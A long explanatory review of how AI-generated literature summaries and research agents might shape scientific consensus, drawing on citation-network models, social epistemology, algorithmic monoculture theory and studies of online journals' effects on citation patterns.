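# Effects of AI-generated literature synthesis on how scientific consensus forms

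## How scientific agreement forms and where AI summaries enter

Scientific consensus is broad agreement among the experts in a field on a claim, for instance that a virus causes COVID-19 or that human activity is warming the climate. Researchers have mostly reached it by finding and judging papers, citing the ones they rely on, and writing reviews for colleagues who lack the time to do the same. Since about 2023, many have used AI literature synthesis for part of this work. This is text that an AI model writes after selecting and summarising research papers in answer to a question. The models are large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce text. A scientist who asks such a tool whether a drug works gets a few pages within minutes, with references to papers the tool selected. If enough scientists rely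 on these tools, that selection may affect what the field comes to believe.

### What counts as consensus

No fixed number of scientists makes a consensus. Dellsén, in *Disagreement and Consensus in Science*, points out that a 51 to 49 split is clearly too little agreement, while requiring 100% would rule out cases that seem legitimate, such as the reported 97% agreement on human-caused warming. He calls full agreement unanimity and uses "dissent" for disagreement with an existing consensus. A headcount may also miss how much influence supporters have, because they may include everyone who shapes what the field studies and publishes. Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, makes institutions part of the test for consensus. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but their view is marginal and the opposite view is thoroughly established, so there is still a consensus.

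People use "scientific consensus" to mean expert opinion, the balance of published papers or the statements of official panels, and these can differ. Surveys measure expert opinion directly. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries and asked how strongly they agreed with one statement about the cause of COVID-19. About a third (6,807) replied.

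Counting papers is an easier way to measure agreement. The historian Naomi Oreskes, whose work Miller describes, sorted the abstracts of papers on global climate change into groups and found none that were sceptical. Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman automated the measurement with an algorithm that looks for clusters in the citation network, assuming that a citation more often signals agreement than disagreement. Critics replied that different clusters appear once positive and negative citations are separated. Vickers and colleagues also object that the exact claim at issue may not appear in any paper, and that a literature spanning several years is a poor guide to what scientists think now.

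Panels produce the formal statements of scientific agreement. According to Virginia Tech's *What is scientific consensus, and how do we achieve it?*, governments set the scope for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and a group of specialists then gathers the evidence and works out where it supports agreement. *Expert Consensus in Science* (2025) treats such deliberation as the usual route to agreement on complex questions, whereas agreement on other questions forms spontaneously among the people working on them. The philosopher Miriam Solomon criticized such panels, using the consensus conferences of the US National Institutes of Health as her example. She argued that a statement is premature while the evidence is insufficient and redundant once it is clear, and that the conferences usually missed the short period in between. Defenders answer that panels take up questions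 on the border of science and policy that ordinary research leaves alone.

An AI literature tool can at best show the balance of findings in the papers it retrieves. The search tool Consensus, for example, displays a percentage on its "Consensus Meter". In *Lost in the AI Search Maze*, a guide for university library users, Tay (2026) warns against treating this percentage as a measure of scientific consensus. The percentage depends on how the question is worded, which papers the search returns and how the software classifies their findings.

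Scientific opinion spreads largely on trust. Scientists cannot check every claim, so when a small minority has examined the evidence and reached a conclusion, the rest can adopt it quickly. Dellsén uses this to explain why agreement sometimes forms so fast. The process stalls if scientists do not communicate with or trust each other, or if the few who examined the evidence disagree, because everyone else then receives mixed signals. An AI summary that obscured such a disagreement would give readers a clear signal that the evidence does not support.

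Trust also limits how much evidence agreement provides. Condorcet's jury theorems show, roughly, that a large group will reach the right answer by majority vote if its members judge independently and each is more likely right than wrong. Miller notes how hard it is to tell when real groups meet those conditions. He imagines a unanimous and apparently solid literature finding that passive smoking does not raise the chance of lung cancer, where tobacco companies funded every study. By the same reasoning, if a thousand scientists all relied on one summary, their agreement is little more evidence than the summary alone, and formal models of agreement make this worry precise.

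### The path of a single finding

In March 2020 the *International Journal of Antimicrobial Agents* published a study of 36 COVID-19 patients by a group in Marseille. It presented hydroxychloroquine, an antimalarial drug, as a possible treatment. The study did not randomly assign patients to receive the drug, so differences between the groups could have had causes other than the drug.

Someone first has to notice a finding like this, through a database search, a colleague or the news. Some of those who notice it read the paper, often only its abstract, and some of these go on to cite it. A citation gives credit and points to evidence. It also helps other researchers find the paper, because they follow reference lists and look at what others cite most. Well-known work and authors therefore tend to become better known, whatever their merits, which the sociologist Robert Merton named the Matthew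 effect. The Marseille paper collected nearly 3,200 citations, according to Prescrire International's *Retracted articles continue to do harm* (2026), but a high count does not amount to endorsement, because an author may cite a paper to attack it.

In an ordinary review article, an expert selects and interprets the papers that seem to matter. A systematic review searches for all studies on a question by a stated method, so that another team could repeat the search, and assesses their quality. A meta-analysis statistically pools the results of several studies to estimate the overall effect and measure how far the studies agree, but the studies must be similar enough to compare. *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* observes that when methods differ too much, researchers commonly fall back on qualitative reviews, which are hard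 to replicate. All these reviews save other people reading, so a mistake in one reaches people who never open the original study.

Other teams meanwhile repeat the work or run larger trials, and the finding gains or loses support. Most findings that fail are gradually forgotten. In serious cases the journal retracts the paper, formally withdrawing it because its findings or conduct cannot be relied on. The hydroxychloroquine paper was not retracted until December 2024, four years and nine months after publication. According to Fortune (2024), the retraction notice cited concerns about publishing ethics and the conduct of research on human participants, as well as doubts that three of the paper's authors had raised about its method and conclusions.

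News of a retraction does not reach everyone who has already used the paper. Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn papers, lists some that received more citations after retraction than before. Prescrire International reports an analysis that found 61 systematic reviews with meta-analyses that included at least one retracted study, all published in highly cited journals between 2013 and 2024. People made nearly all of these errors with ordinary tools, so any fair test of AI has to compare it with that record.

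### How an AI literature tool answers a question

An LLM can answer without looking anything up, generating text from patterns it learned in training. Its answers may then include hallucinated citations, which are references to works that do not exist. *OpenScholar* reports a hallucinated citation rate of 78–90% for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken.

The alternative is retrieval, in which a tool searches a database for papers before the model writes. OpenScholar, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built with the University of Washington, searches 45 million open-access papers, and its citations are about as accurate as those of human experts. Its developers still say that such systems cannot fully automate literature synthesis (Nature Asia, 2026). Retrieval works well against invented references but less well against subtler errors. *A two-stage RAG-LLM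 pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* lists two such errors, attributing a finding to the wrong source and producing a summary that reflects the model's training data instead of the papers it retrieved.

Ai2's own research assistant, Asta, is unusually well documented. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2025), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, trace what happens after a user types a question:

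1. Asta interprets the question and rewrites it as two queries, one made of keywords and one meant to capture its meaning.
2. It sends both to Semantic Scholar, Ai2's database of research papers. The keyword query runs over about 108 million abstracts. The other runs over short passages from more than 12 million full texts, and compares strings of numbers (embeddings) that represent the meaning of the query and of each passage.
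3. It ranks up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts by a mix of word overlap and similarity of meaning, and a further model then re-orders them.
4. It keeps the 50 most relevant passages and extracts quotes from them.
5. It groups the quotes by theme, and the themes become the sections of the answer.
6. It writes the text and attaches references, which the user can click to check. A sentence with no passage behind it gets the label "LLM memory".

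Each of these steps discards papers, sometimes systematically. Semantic Scholar's search emphasises direct title matches and recent, highly cited papers, which introduces a slight Matthew effect in the second step. Asta can also cite a paper it found only as a reference in a passage from another paper, using only the cited paper's abstract.

The choice of papers can also change when a question is repeated. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa put ten questions to Asta on 29 October 2025 and again four days later. For one question, 21 of the 22 papers cited the first time were cited again; for another, only 13 of 38 were. The sample was small and covered only the study of science itself, but it shows that a single answer is one of several the tool could give.

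"Deep research" agents repeat the cycle. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model reasons about what it still lacks, issues a narrower query, reads the best results, and continues until it has enough to write a long answer. The search can cover several databases. For example, the literature agent in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) queries seven, including PubMed for biomedicine and ClinicalTrials.gov.

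*MuninAI* (2026) describes an agent that splits a question into sub-questions, gathers roughly 100 candidate papers, and reads 25 to 30 of them in full. Its designers require it to show where papers disagree instead of blending their findings into one, and to record whether it used the full text, the abstract or a snippet of each reference. The second requirement is sensible because a report "based on 100 sources" may have used only the abstracts of 70.

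Tay's guide, updated in September 2026, covers the main tools now on offer:

| Tool | What it searches | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | A broad academic index, with full text from partner publishers | A quick answer with references, or a deeper search |
| Undermind | Open sources such as Semantic Scholar; titles and abstracts only for paywalled papers | An iterative search of around ten minutes, and a report |
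| Scopus AI | The selective Scopus database | Topic summaries, concept maps and reports |
| Google Scholar Labs | Google Scholar | Papers, with the reason each may be useful |
| Scite | Academic papers and the passages that cite them | Labels for supporting and contrasting citations |
| Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude research modes | By default, the open web | A long report with references |

Academic tools like Consensus and Undermind generally check that each cited paper exists, but as Tay says, such checks can't guarantee that the tool describes the paper correctly.

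Most early products ran a fixed sequence of steps. Some newer ones, such as Elicit's Research Agents and Undermind's Projects, let the model choose its own tools. As a result, Tay notes in *From Fixed Search Workflows to Agentic Academic Search*, they may take a different path on each run without the user realising it.

More searching has not made deep research agents thorough. *TaxoBench* (2026) compared the papers these agents found with those experts had cited on the same topics. The best agent found 21% of the papers the experts cited, and the best of three newer agents found 25%, mainly by listing more papers. An expert's list is not the only reasonable one, but a gap this wide means a reader of an agent's report sees a different literature from the one the expert worked with.

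### Four possible effects

The first possible effect is on citation concentration, the degree to which citations go to a small share of papers. Studies often measure it with the top-decile share, which is the fraction of all citations that goes to the most-cited tenth of papers, or the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared citation shares of all papers. If ten papers have two citations each, every paper holds a tenth of the 20 citations, so the top-decile share is 10% and the HHI is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. If one paper instead has eleven citations and the other nine have one each, the top-decile share rises to 55% and the HHI to 0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325.

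The HHI also depends on how many papers there are (a hundred equally cited papers score 0.01), so it can fall in a growing field while the top tenth keeps its share. A larger rise in concentration in citations made by authors who adopt the tools than in those made by similar authors who do not would be evidence of an AI effect. Similar changes in both groups, or a rise that began before the tools arrived, would count against it.

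Homogenization means that different researchers come to read, cite or conclude the same things. It can happen without concentration, as when a whole field cites the same hundred papers equally often. The worry is algorithmic monoculture, in which many people rely on the same system, or on systems that make similar choices, and so make the same errors. Times Higher Education reports that Elicit, Consensus and Undermind all use Semantic Scholar, which makes it plausible that they miss the same papers. Asta's shifting reference lists, by contrast, suggest that its users may not all see the same papers. Comparing researchers who put the same question to AI tools with researchers who search for themselves would test the worry. More overlap in the first group's reading lists and conclusions would support it, especially where the shared conclusion is wrong, while equal or less overlap would weaken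 it.

AI tools may also amplify bad work by citing retracted papers without a warning, inventing references that later authors copy, or stating weak findings too confidently. A retracted paper in an AI answer proves little by itself, given the 61 reviews that contained one. Evidence for the effect would be a higher rate of retracted papers than in comparable human work, or a retracted claim or invented reference shown to have passed from an AI answer into later papers. If AI tools flagged retractions more reliably than human reviewers, that would be evidence against it.

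Finally, errors might be corrected sooner. *Automating the practice of science* notes that a human reviewer may integrate a few hundred articles, while a model could take in thousands or even millions. A system working at that scale could update a review when a new trial appears, or check a paper's numbers before others build on them. Evidence of faster correction would include a shorter delay between a contradicting result or a retraction and the change in reviews and citations, together with errors that AI found and people confirmed. Evidence against it would include an unchanged delay, or so many false alarms that checking them took more time than the tools saved.

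## What formal models predict

Formal models of science represent scientists as agents who follow a few simple rules, so that researchers can work out what a community of them would do. A model can show that an effect follows from its assumptions, but not that real scientists meet those assumptions. Most of the models below are older than AI literature tools, and they apply to those tools only where the tools change something the model depends on, such as how many people see the same evidence.

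### Citations that attract citations

In 1976 Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, put the Matthew effect into a formula. In his model, a paper gains new citations at a rate proportional to the number it already has plus a constant. The constant lets uncited papers gain their first citation. Price's rule was linear, as *The shortest path to complex networks* notes, and later versions raise the citation count to a power.

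If two papers have 10 and 5 citations and the constant is ignored, new citations split 10 to 5 (67% to 33%) with a power of 1 and 100 to 25 (80% to 20%) with a power of 2.

The difference grows with time. Under a power of 1, new citations arrive in the same ratio as the old ones, so on average the leader keeps its two-thirds share. Under a power of 2, the next 15 citations split 12 to 3, for totals of 22 and 8, and the leader now attracts 88% of new citations. After another 30 citations, the leader has about four times as many as its rival and attracts 95% of new ones. Any power above 1 has this result because each gain in the leader's share makes its next gain larger, though it takes longer with a power close to 1. Under a power below 1, the gap in share closes.

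Across a whole literature, a power above 1 produces what *The transition towards immortality* (2013) calls a "winner takes all" network. *Connectivity transitions in networks with super-linear preferential attachment* gives exact results for a simple version in which each new paper cites one earlier paper. If the power is above 1.5, for example, only a finite number of papers ever collect more than two citations, however large the literature grows.

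Measured powers lie near the boundary. *The Matthew effect in empirical data* (2014) reports an early estimate of 0.95 for papers in *Physical Review Letters*. *Stochastic dynamic model of a growing network based on self-exciting point process* (Golosovsky and Solomon, 2012) reports 1.25 to 1.3 for 40,195 physics papers from 1984. At 1.25, the two papers in the example would split new citations 70 to 30.

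Citations in physics have not all gone to a single paper, so the simple rule must leave something out. It ignores age, for example, and researchers stop citing most papers after some years. According to *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (2018), the most connected members of some networks also attract fewer new links than the rule predicts. The paper's subtitle raises the question of whether the rich or the fit get richer. If good papers attract citations because they are good, a high count is partly a sign of quality, and some concentration is deserved.

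The prediction for AI tools depends on whether they use citation counts. A search step that favours highly cited papers, as Semantic Scholar's does slightly, would raise the power if many scientists relied on it. A tool that matched papers to questions by content alone would weaken the loop, and could bring neglected papers to people who would otherwise have followed reference lists. *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research* (2025) simulated a growing citation network with LLM agents as authors, and also found cumulative advantage. This is weak evidence that AI itself adds to the effect, because the simulation started from a real citation network and the models had learned from human writing.

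### Agreement that comes too early

In 2007, the philosopher Kevin Zollman published a model of what scientists come to believe, whereas cumulative advantage concerns which papers they cite. He found that a scientific community can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the model with doctors who choose between two drugs. The doctors know that the old drug works half the time, but not that the new one works 50.1% of the time. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better, and gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she favours. She then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, to revise her belief based on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. Only doctors who prescribe the new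 drug produce information about it.

Zollman compared a network in which every doctor sees everyone's results with a ring in which each doctor sees only two neighbours' results. The full network agreed sooner but settled on the worse drug more often. The new drug is only slightly better than the old one, so about 46% of 1,000-patient batches make it look worse. In the full network, a run of misleading results reaches everyone at once. If all the doctors then give up on the new drug, nobody tests it any more and no later evidence can change their minds. In the ring, somebody usually keeps testing it.

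Rosenstock and her colleagues reran the model at least 10,000 times at each of a much wider range of settings. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%, where only about one batch of results in twenty is misleading. Larger samples and larger communities also shrank the advantage. With 100 doctors and the original success rate of 50.1%, the ring reached the correct consensus in every run and the full network did so in 99.12% of runs, but the ring took 1,977 rounds to reach consensus, compared with 20 for the full network.

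They conclude that less communication helps only where learning is hard because there are few researchers, samples are small and the theories are nearly equal. Even then, they think other remedies are better, such as having some scientists keep testing an unpopular theory or setting stricter standards for how much data a conclusion needs. They agree with Zollman that, in all the models they discuss, a field does better if its members disagree for a while.

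A literature tool that everyone uses resembles the full network. The model therefore predicts faster agreement nearly everywhere, and more mistaken agreement mainly in small fields with small studies. In a large field with good data, a tool that spreads results widely should help. The sociologist James Evans made a related claim in 2008, that online journals might speed up consensus while narrowing the range of research behind it.

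The doctors in this model share raw results, whereas an AI summary gives readers an interpretation. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, distinguish these two kinds of sharing in a model of the eighteenth-century dispute over whether burning releases a substance called phlogiston or takes up oxygen. Half of their sixteen agents observed only how much gas a burning material absorbed, which both theories predicted equally well. The other half observed the change in its weight, which favoured oxygen. The two groups ended up supporting different theories when they shared only what each theory predicted, but both chose oxygen when they also shared how strongly they supported each theory.

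Hallgren and his colleagues infer that an AI system for science should keep considering rival theories and report the support for each. A summary that combined the theories into one estimate would leave out the message that changed minds in their simulation. But that message helped because the agents who watched the weight had the decisive evidence. If that evidence had been misleading, sharing their conclusion would have spread the mistake, as in Zollman's full network.

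### Readers who share an error

If eleven scientists independently judge the evidence on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time, in line with Condorcet's reasoning. If all eleven instead copy one AI tool that is right 80% of the time, each scientist becomes more reliable, but the majority's accuracy falls to 80% because it is right only when the tool is.

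When a shared tool replaces independent readers, the loss in accuracy depends on how many readers it replaces and how accurate they were. The majority of three independent readers who are each right 70% of the time is correct 78% of the time, so a tool that is right more often than that beats them. The same tool also beats eleven readers who are each right 55% of the time, whose majority is correct 63% of the time. A shared tool should therefore help where few people have examined a question or where nearly everyone finds it hard. It does harm where it replaces the judgement of a large and competent field, unless it is more accurate than that field's majority.

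If the eleven scientists first judge for themselves and follow the tool only when they split six to five, they are right 94% of the time. The order matters because a scientist who reads the AI summary first no longer votes independently.

These figures overstate the independence of the humans, who read the same papers and learned the same methods. Using a variety of AI products would not necessarily restore independence. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* that eleven models from three companies favoured largely the same papers.

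*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing a tool can leave its users worse off overall, even when each acts sensibly. In its model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its ranking who is still available.

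If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the next name on the same list, along with any error that put it there, instead of getting a fresh judgement from its own evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt even though together they would hire better people by using their own evaluators.

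The proof needs two conditions. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first candidate on either list must still be better on average than the second. The firm that chooses second must also do better when the other firm's ranking is less accurate, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. The paradox disappears if the algorithm is good enough, since a perfect ranking would give the firms the two best candidates.

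The analogy with science is limited because only one firm can hire a given person, while any number of scientists can read a paper or accept a claim. The theorem fits laboratories choosing which lead to pursue better than it fits readers weighing evidence. Two laboratories that ask the same tool for the most promising lead may both get a good one and leave a better one unexplored. The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated how much a hiring market with shared advice can lose and concluded that monoculture posed no grave risk to overall welfare there, though it left open whether the same holds in other models of monoculture.

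### One study counted three times

Sources can also share an error by repeating the same evidence. The likelihood ratio of a study is the probability of its result if a claim is true, divided by the probability of that result if the claim is false. Suppose a reader starts at even odds and finds three independent studies, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds become 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. If the reader instead finds three reviews that all rest on one such study, the justified odds are only 3 to 1, or 75%. A reader who counts the reviews as three independent studies will be about 96% sure of a claim that has a one in four chance of being false.

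Human authors have always made the mistake of treating reviews of the same study as independent sources, and the number of reviews that draw on each study affects how often they do. If AI makes reviews easier to produce, many more of them may draw on the same study, and a tool that later retrieves those reviews may present them as several sources. *RAG Collapse* (2026), which simulates models that retrieve documents they wrote themselves, notes that a person can start the same loop by basing an article on a chatbot's answer. AI-text detectors would not flag the article, because a person wrote the words.

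Systematic reviewers have long tried to avoid double counting by looking for the original studies and counting each one once. An AI tool that traced every review back to its studies would reduce double counting in the same way.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study a more general form of the loop. In their model, each person starts with one noisy estimate of a quantity. In every round, people replace their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of those they listen to. An AI system also averages people's current estimates and publishes the result, which people mix into their own. The AI system is soon averaging opinions it has already shaped. Everyone ends up agreeing, and the question is how far the agreed figure lies from the plain average of the starting estimates, which is the best use of the information they had.

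One model has a larger and a smaller group whose members mostly listen to their own side. When the AI system updates quickly, no appreciable range of training weights on the two groups reliably improves on having no AI, whatever the degree of segregation and reliance on the tool. When it updates slowly, there is a range of weights that does. If the larger group is twice the size of the smaller, both rely on the tool equally, and more than 80% of the training weight goes to the larger group, the outcome is worse than without AI.

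When two topics each had their own tool, trained on the people with first-hand information about it, learning improved on both. Replacing the two tools with a single general one made learning worse on at least one topic. By analogy, a tool that draws on a field's primary studies would be safer than a general chatbot that learns from everything people write about the field. The model's harshest assumption is that no new evidence arrives after the start. In practice, scientists keep running experiments, which should weaken the feedback loop wherever the experiments are frequent and independent of the tool's output.

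### Illusions of understanding

In the eleven-reader example, the group could protect itself if it knew that its members had all copied one source. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that scientists who rely on AI may not notice this. Their argument contains no equations. They describe four roles that scientists imagine for AI, and literature synthesis belongs to the Oracle, which searches, evaluates and summarises research.

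Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists rely on each other's work because they trust each other, and that AI tools invite the same trust because they seem objective and give simple answers. People then easily mistake the tool's apparent understanding for their own, which Messeri and Crockett call an illusion of explanatory depth.

Research that suits AI tools can crowd out other questions and methods in a field, which Messeri and Crockett call a monoculture of knowing. Scientists may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can help them test. Messeri and Crockett also describe a monoculture of knowers, in which an AI tool replaces people of varied training and background, and scientists treat its output as neutral although it reflects the tool's developers and training data. Both monocultures would make a field slower to find its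 own mistakes.

The evidence is strongest for effects on individuals. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people who searched the internet for explanations, and students who answered test questions with AI help, overestimated their own knowledge. For whole fields, they rely on analogy and on signs that AI use in research is growing. They do not oppose AI in science, and they see little risk in routine tasks or in work a scientist could do unaided. But they think monocultures could form even among competent users, because AI-assisted research is more productive and would therefore spread.

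They also say that better AI models would not remove the problem. The example of the eleven readers supports this only in part. A tool that was right 95% of the time would be right more often than the independent majority, at 92%, so better models can make shared errors rarer. The remaining errors would still reach all the readers at once, and nobody would be in a position to notice them.

Stuart (2025) is more hopeful in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*. He argues that no current or near-future algorithm has the practical understanding he describes, but that scientists can gain more of it by using AI to build their own skills. On this view, the effect of AI summaries depends on whether scientists use them to learn how to judge a literature or to avoid judging it.

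*Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding* argues that the essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* mistakes the limits of individual scientists for failures of science as a whole. The same objection applies to Messeri and Crockett where they move from experiments on individuals to predictions about fields, since a community can correct errors that its members miss. It is weaker against their main worry, that AI will remove the variety that makes such correction possible.

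### Simulated communities that rely on AI

Since 2025, several groups have simulated communities that include AI. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) extends a puzzle that the anthropologist Alan Rogers described in 1988. Its 1,000 simulated agents live in a world that occasionally changes. An agent can investigate the world, which carries a penalty and succeeds about 63% of the time, or copy an AI system without penalty. The AI system's knowledge matches the average agent's from the previous round.

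At first, agents do better by copying than by investigating. As more agents copy, fewer investigate, and the AI system's knowledge goes out of date when the world changes. Agents keep switching to copying until it is no better than investigating. The community's average understanding then settles at the same level as it would without the AI system. Making the AI system cheaper or more reliable relative to copying other people did not change this result.

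The result depends on an AI system that adds nothing of its own and on agents who copy without checking. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations in which the paradox disappears once people can override the AI and learn for themselves when copying it fails. For a scientist, this would mean reading the original papers when a summary does not hold up. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) describes another way to avoid the paradox, using three AI systems that learned from different groups, one of which contained only agents who had investigated for themselves. Directing each learner to a suitable system greatly raised the community's understanding.

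Some economists fear that relying on AI could shrink shared knowledge. A doctor who works through a hard diagnosis also adds a little to medical knowledge. If AI supplies the diagnosis, that contribution is lost, and eventually the AI has less to draw on. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that in the model behind this fear, knowledge collapses only under certain conditions, and that collapse is unlikely if professional norms, curiosity or obligation keep people making the effort. Research has all three, since scientists earn their positions by adding to public knowledge, but a scientist can also meet a publication target with work that adds little.

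*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) directly tests the idea of a monoculture of knowing. In the model's main setting, 100 research teams each make 20 yes-or-no decisions about how to approach a problem, and the value of each decision depends on nine others. In each round, a team may copy a more successful neighbour, try one change within its expertise, or ask an AI tool. The tool can advise on ten of the decisions, and it recommends the choices of whichever team is currently doing best. A team accepts the advice only if doing so improves its own results.

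This uniform advice reduced the diversity of approaches by 25% on average. It improved the final results only when the ten decisions could be settled largely independently of the other ten, teams used the tool moderately, and teams had limited expertise. Otherwise it helped little or did harm. Teams with broad expertise often did better at first but worse later, because everyone settled too soon on a decent approach. When the two sets of decisions were largely independent, lower diversity accompanied better results, so convergence alone does not prove harm.

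Fazelpour and colleagues also tested two remedies. Recommending a random team from the top tenth, instead of always the best one, helped only with problems that split cleanly into parts. Tailoring advice to each team's situation helped across a much wider range of problems and sometimes preserved diversity. But that version of the tool had complete information about the team's decisions and the exact effect of each change, which no literature tool has about its users. A version that sometimes made errors did slightly worse but showed the same overall pattern.

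In all these runs a team could tell at once whether a recommendation worked, so bad advice wasted only one round. Scientists who read a summary outside their own specialty often cannot tell, and may build on a mistake for years. Fazelpour and colleagues therefore expect unsuitable advice to do far more harm in practice than in their simulation.

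## What online journals and search engines did to citations

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, publishers put their journals online, along with decades of back issues. *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (Evans, 2008) found that as more back issues went online, citations shifted to more recent work and became concentrated on fewer articles and journals, although wider access might have been expected to broaden what scientists cited. Other researchers soon reported that citations were becoming less concentrated and that references were getting older.

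### Evans's design and explanation

Evans combined data on 34 million articles and their citations from 1945 to 2005 with a directory that recorded, from 1998, which journals were online and how far back their archives went. He compared each journal, and each subfield, only with itself as its online archive grew (a fixed-effects method), because comparing online journals with print ones would mostly have picked up other differences between them. He also adjusted for the year and for the length of the citing articles and their reference lists. When he studied the age of cited work, he adjusted for how old the words in the titles were, in case scientists had moved on to newer subjects.

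The estimated effects were large. Putting five more years of back issues online, both by subscription and for free, would reduce the number of articles cited at least once from 600 to 200 for a typical journal and from 25,000 to 15,000 for a typical subfield. Fifteen more years online would lower the average age of cited work from 5.6 years to less than 4.5. Ten more years of subscription access would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which measures how concentrated citations are, from 0.088 to 0.105 within a journal.

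Free access had a more mixed effect, slightly lowering the concentration of citations within journals while raising it within subfields. Open Access News' *Online researchers have access to more articles but cite fewer* (2008) quotes the blogger Bill Hooker, who concluded that paid access caused the narrowing. Libraries facing rising prices keep only the journals they can't do without, and their users cite what they can read. Paid access may be part of the cause, but Evans also found that each extra year of free access was associated with 14% fewer distinct articles cited.

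Evans's own explanation is that people look for papers differently online. Someone leafing through a printed volume comes across useful articles they weren't looking for. Someone searching online goes straight to the closest matches and then follows links to papers that others have cited. They quickly see the prevailing opinion and tend to follow it, so small, nearly random differences between papers grow into large ones. Evans concluded that online journals speed up consensus, and that findings that do not win agreement quickly are soon forgotten. Phil Davis, in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Online journal paradox* (2008), blamed the tools that came with online access, such as links to related articles and rankings by relevance or citation count, rather than the access itself.

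This part of the argument applies most directly to AI literature tools, which search and follow links for the reader, but it also has the least evidence behind it. Evans had no data on what anyone searched for or clicked, and he did not measure whether scientists agreed with each other.

### The reply

In *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008) studied the literature as a whole. They counted the citations that 27 million papers received within two and five years of publication, and measured concentration by the share of papers cited at least once, the share of papers needed to account for 20%, 50% or 80% of all citations, and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI).

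Between 1990 and 2005, citations spread across a larger share of papers in every field except the humanities, which showed no trend. In medicine, 24% of the papers published in 1990 accounted for 80% of the citations, compared with 33% of those published in 2005. That share rose from 23% to 28% in the natural sciences and engineering and from 19% to 28% in the social sciences. In medicine and the natural sciences, citations had become more concentrated from the 1960s until about 1990, so the trend reversed before most journals were online.

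The same three researchers also disputed Evans's claim about age in a letter to *Science*, which Open Access News excerpts. The median age of references in science and engineering rose from 4.5 years in 1955 to more than 7 in 2004. They suggested that Evans had observed a temporary phase. In nuclear physics and astrophysics, where online access came earliest, references got younger for some years in the 1990s and then older from 2000 to 2007. Carol Tenopir, who had studied scholars' reading habits since 1977, found, contrary to Evans, that researchers were reading more old articles and drawing on more journals than a decade before.

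### How both results can stand

Evans estimated the effect of online access on citations, while Larivière and colleagues measured the overall trend. In Evans's data, the number of distinct articles scientists cited rose every year from 1965 to 2005, but he claimed it would have risen further if the journals had stayed in print. For example, a subfield might cite 20,000 distinct articles in one year and 30,000 a decade later, when it would have cited 35,000 without the web. Online access would then have reduced the number by 5,000, even though the total rose by 10,000 over the decade.

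Larivière and colleagues accept that their data leave out online availability, so they cannot rule out that it reduces the number of articles cited. They still call the effect marginal or an artefact, which goes beyond their evidence. But their results do make the size of Evans's estimate hard to believe, since a two-thirds cut in the number of cited articles should have been visible in the totals.

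Evans compared each journal with itself over time. Publishers chose which back issues to put online and when, so if a field was changing for other reasons at the same time, those changes would look like effects of the web. Larivière and colleagues add that he did not properly allow for the delay between finding a paper and publishing an article that cites it.

Part of the disagreement arises because the HHI falls as a field grows, even if nobody changes how they cite. If a field doubles in size, with twice as many papers at every citation count, the HHI halves. Larivière and colleagues themselves attribute the long fall in the HHI to growth in the number of papers.

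Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*, showed that the HHI is not the only measure with this problem. They simulated a literature in which papers' relative chances of attracting a citation never changed. Any paper in the top 1% was always 64 times as likely to attract the next citation as any paper in the bottom 70%. They then let the number of papers and citations grow as they did between 1996 and 2014. The HHI, the share of uncited papers and the Gini coefficient all fell, as if citations were spreading out. The Gini coefficient is 0 when every paper has the same number of citations and close to 1 when one paper has nearly all of them. The reason for the falls is easiest to see with uncited papers. If 1,000 papers share 500 citations, at least half of them go uncited, but with 1,000 citations every paper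 could have one.

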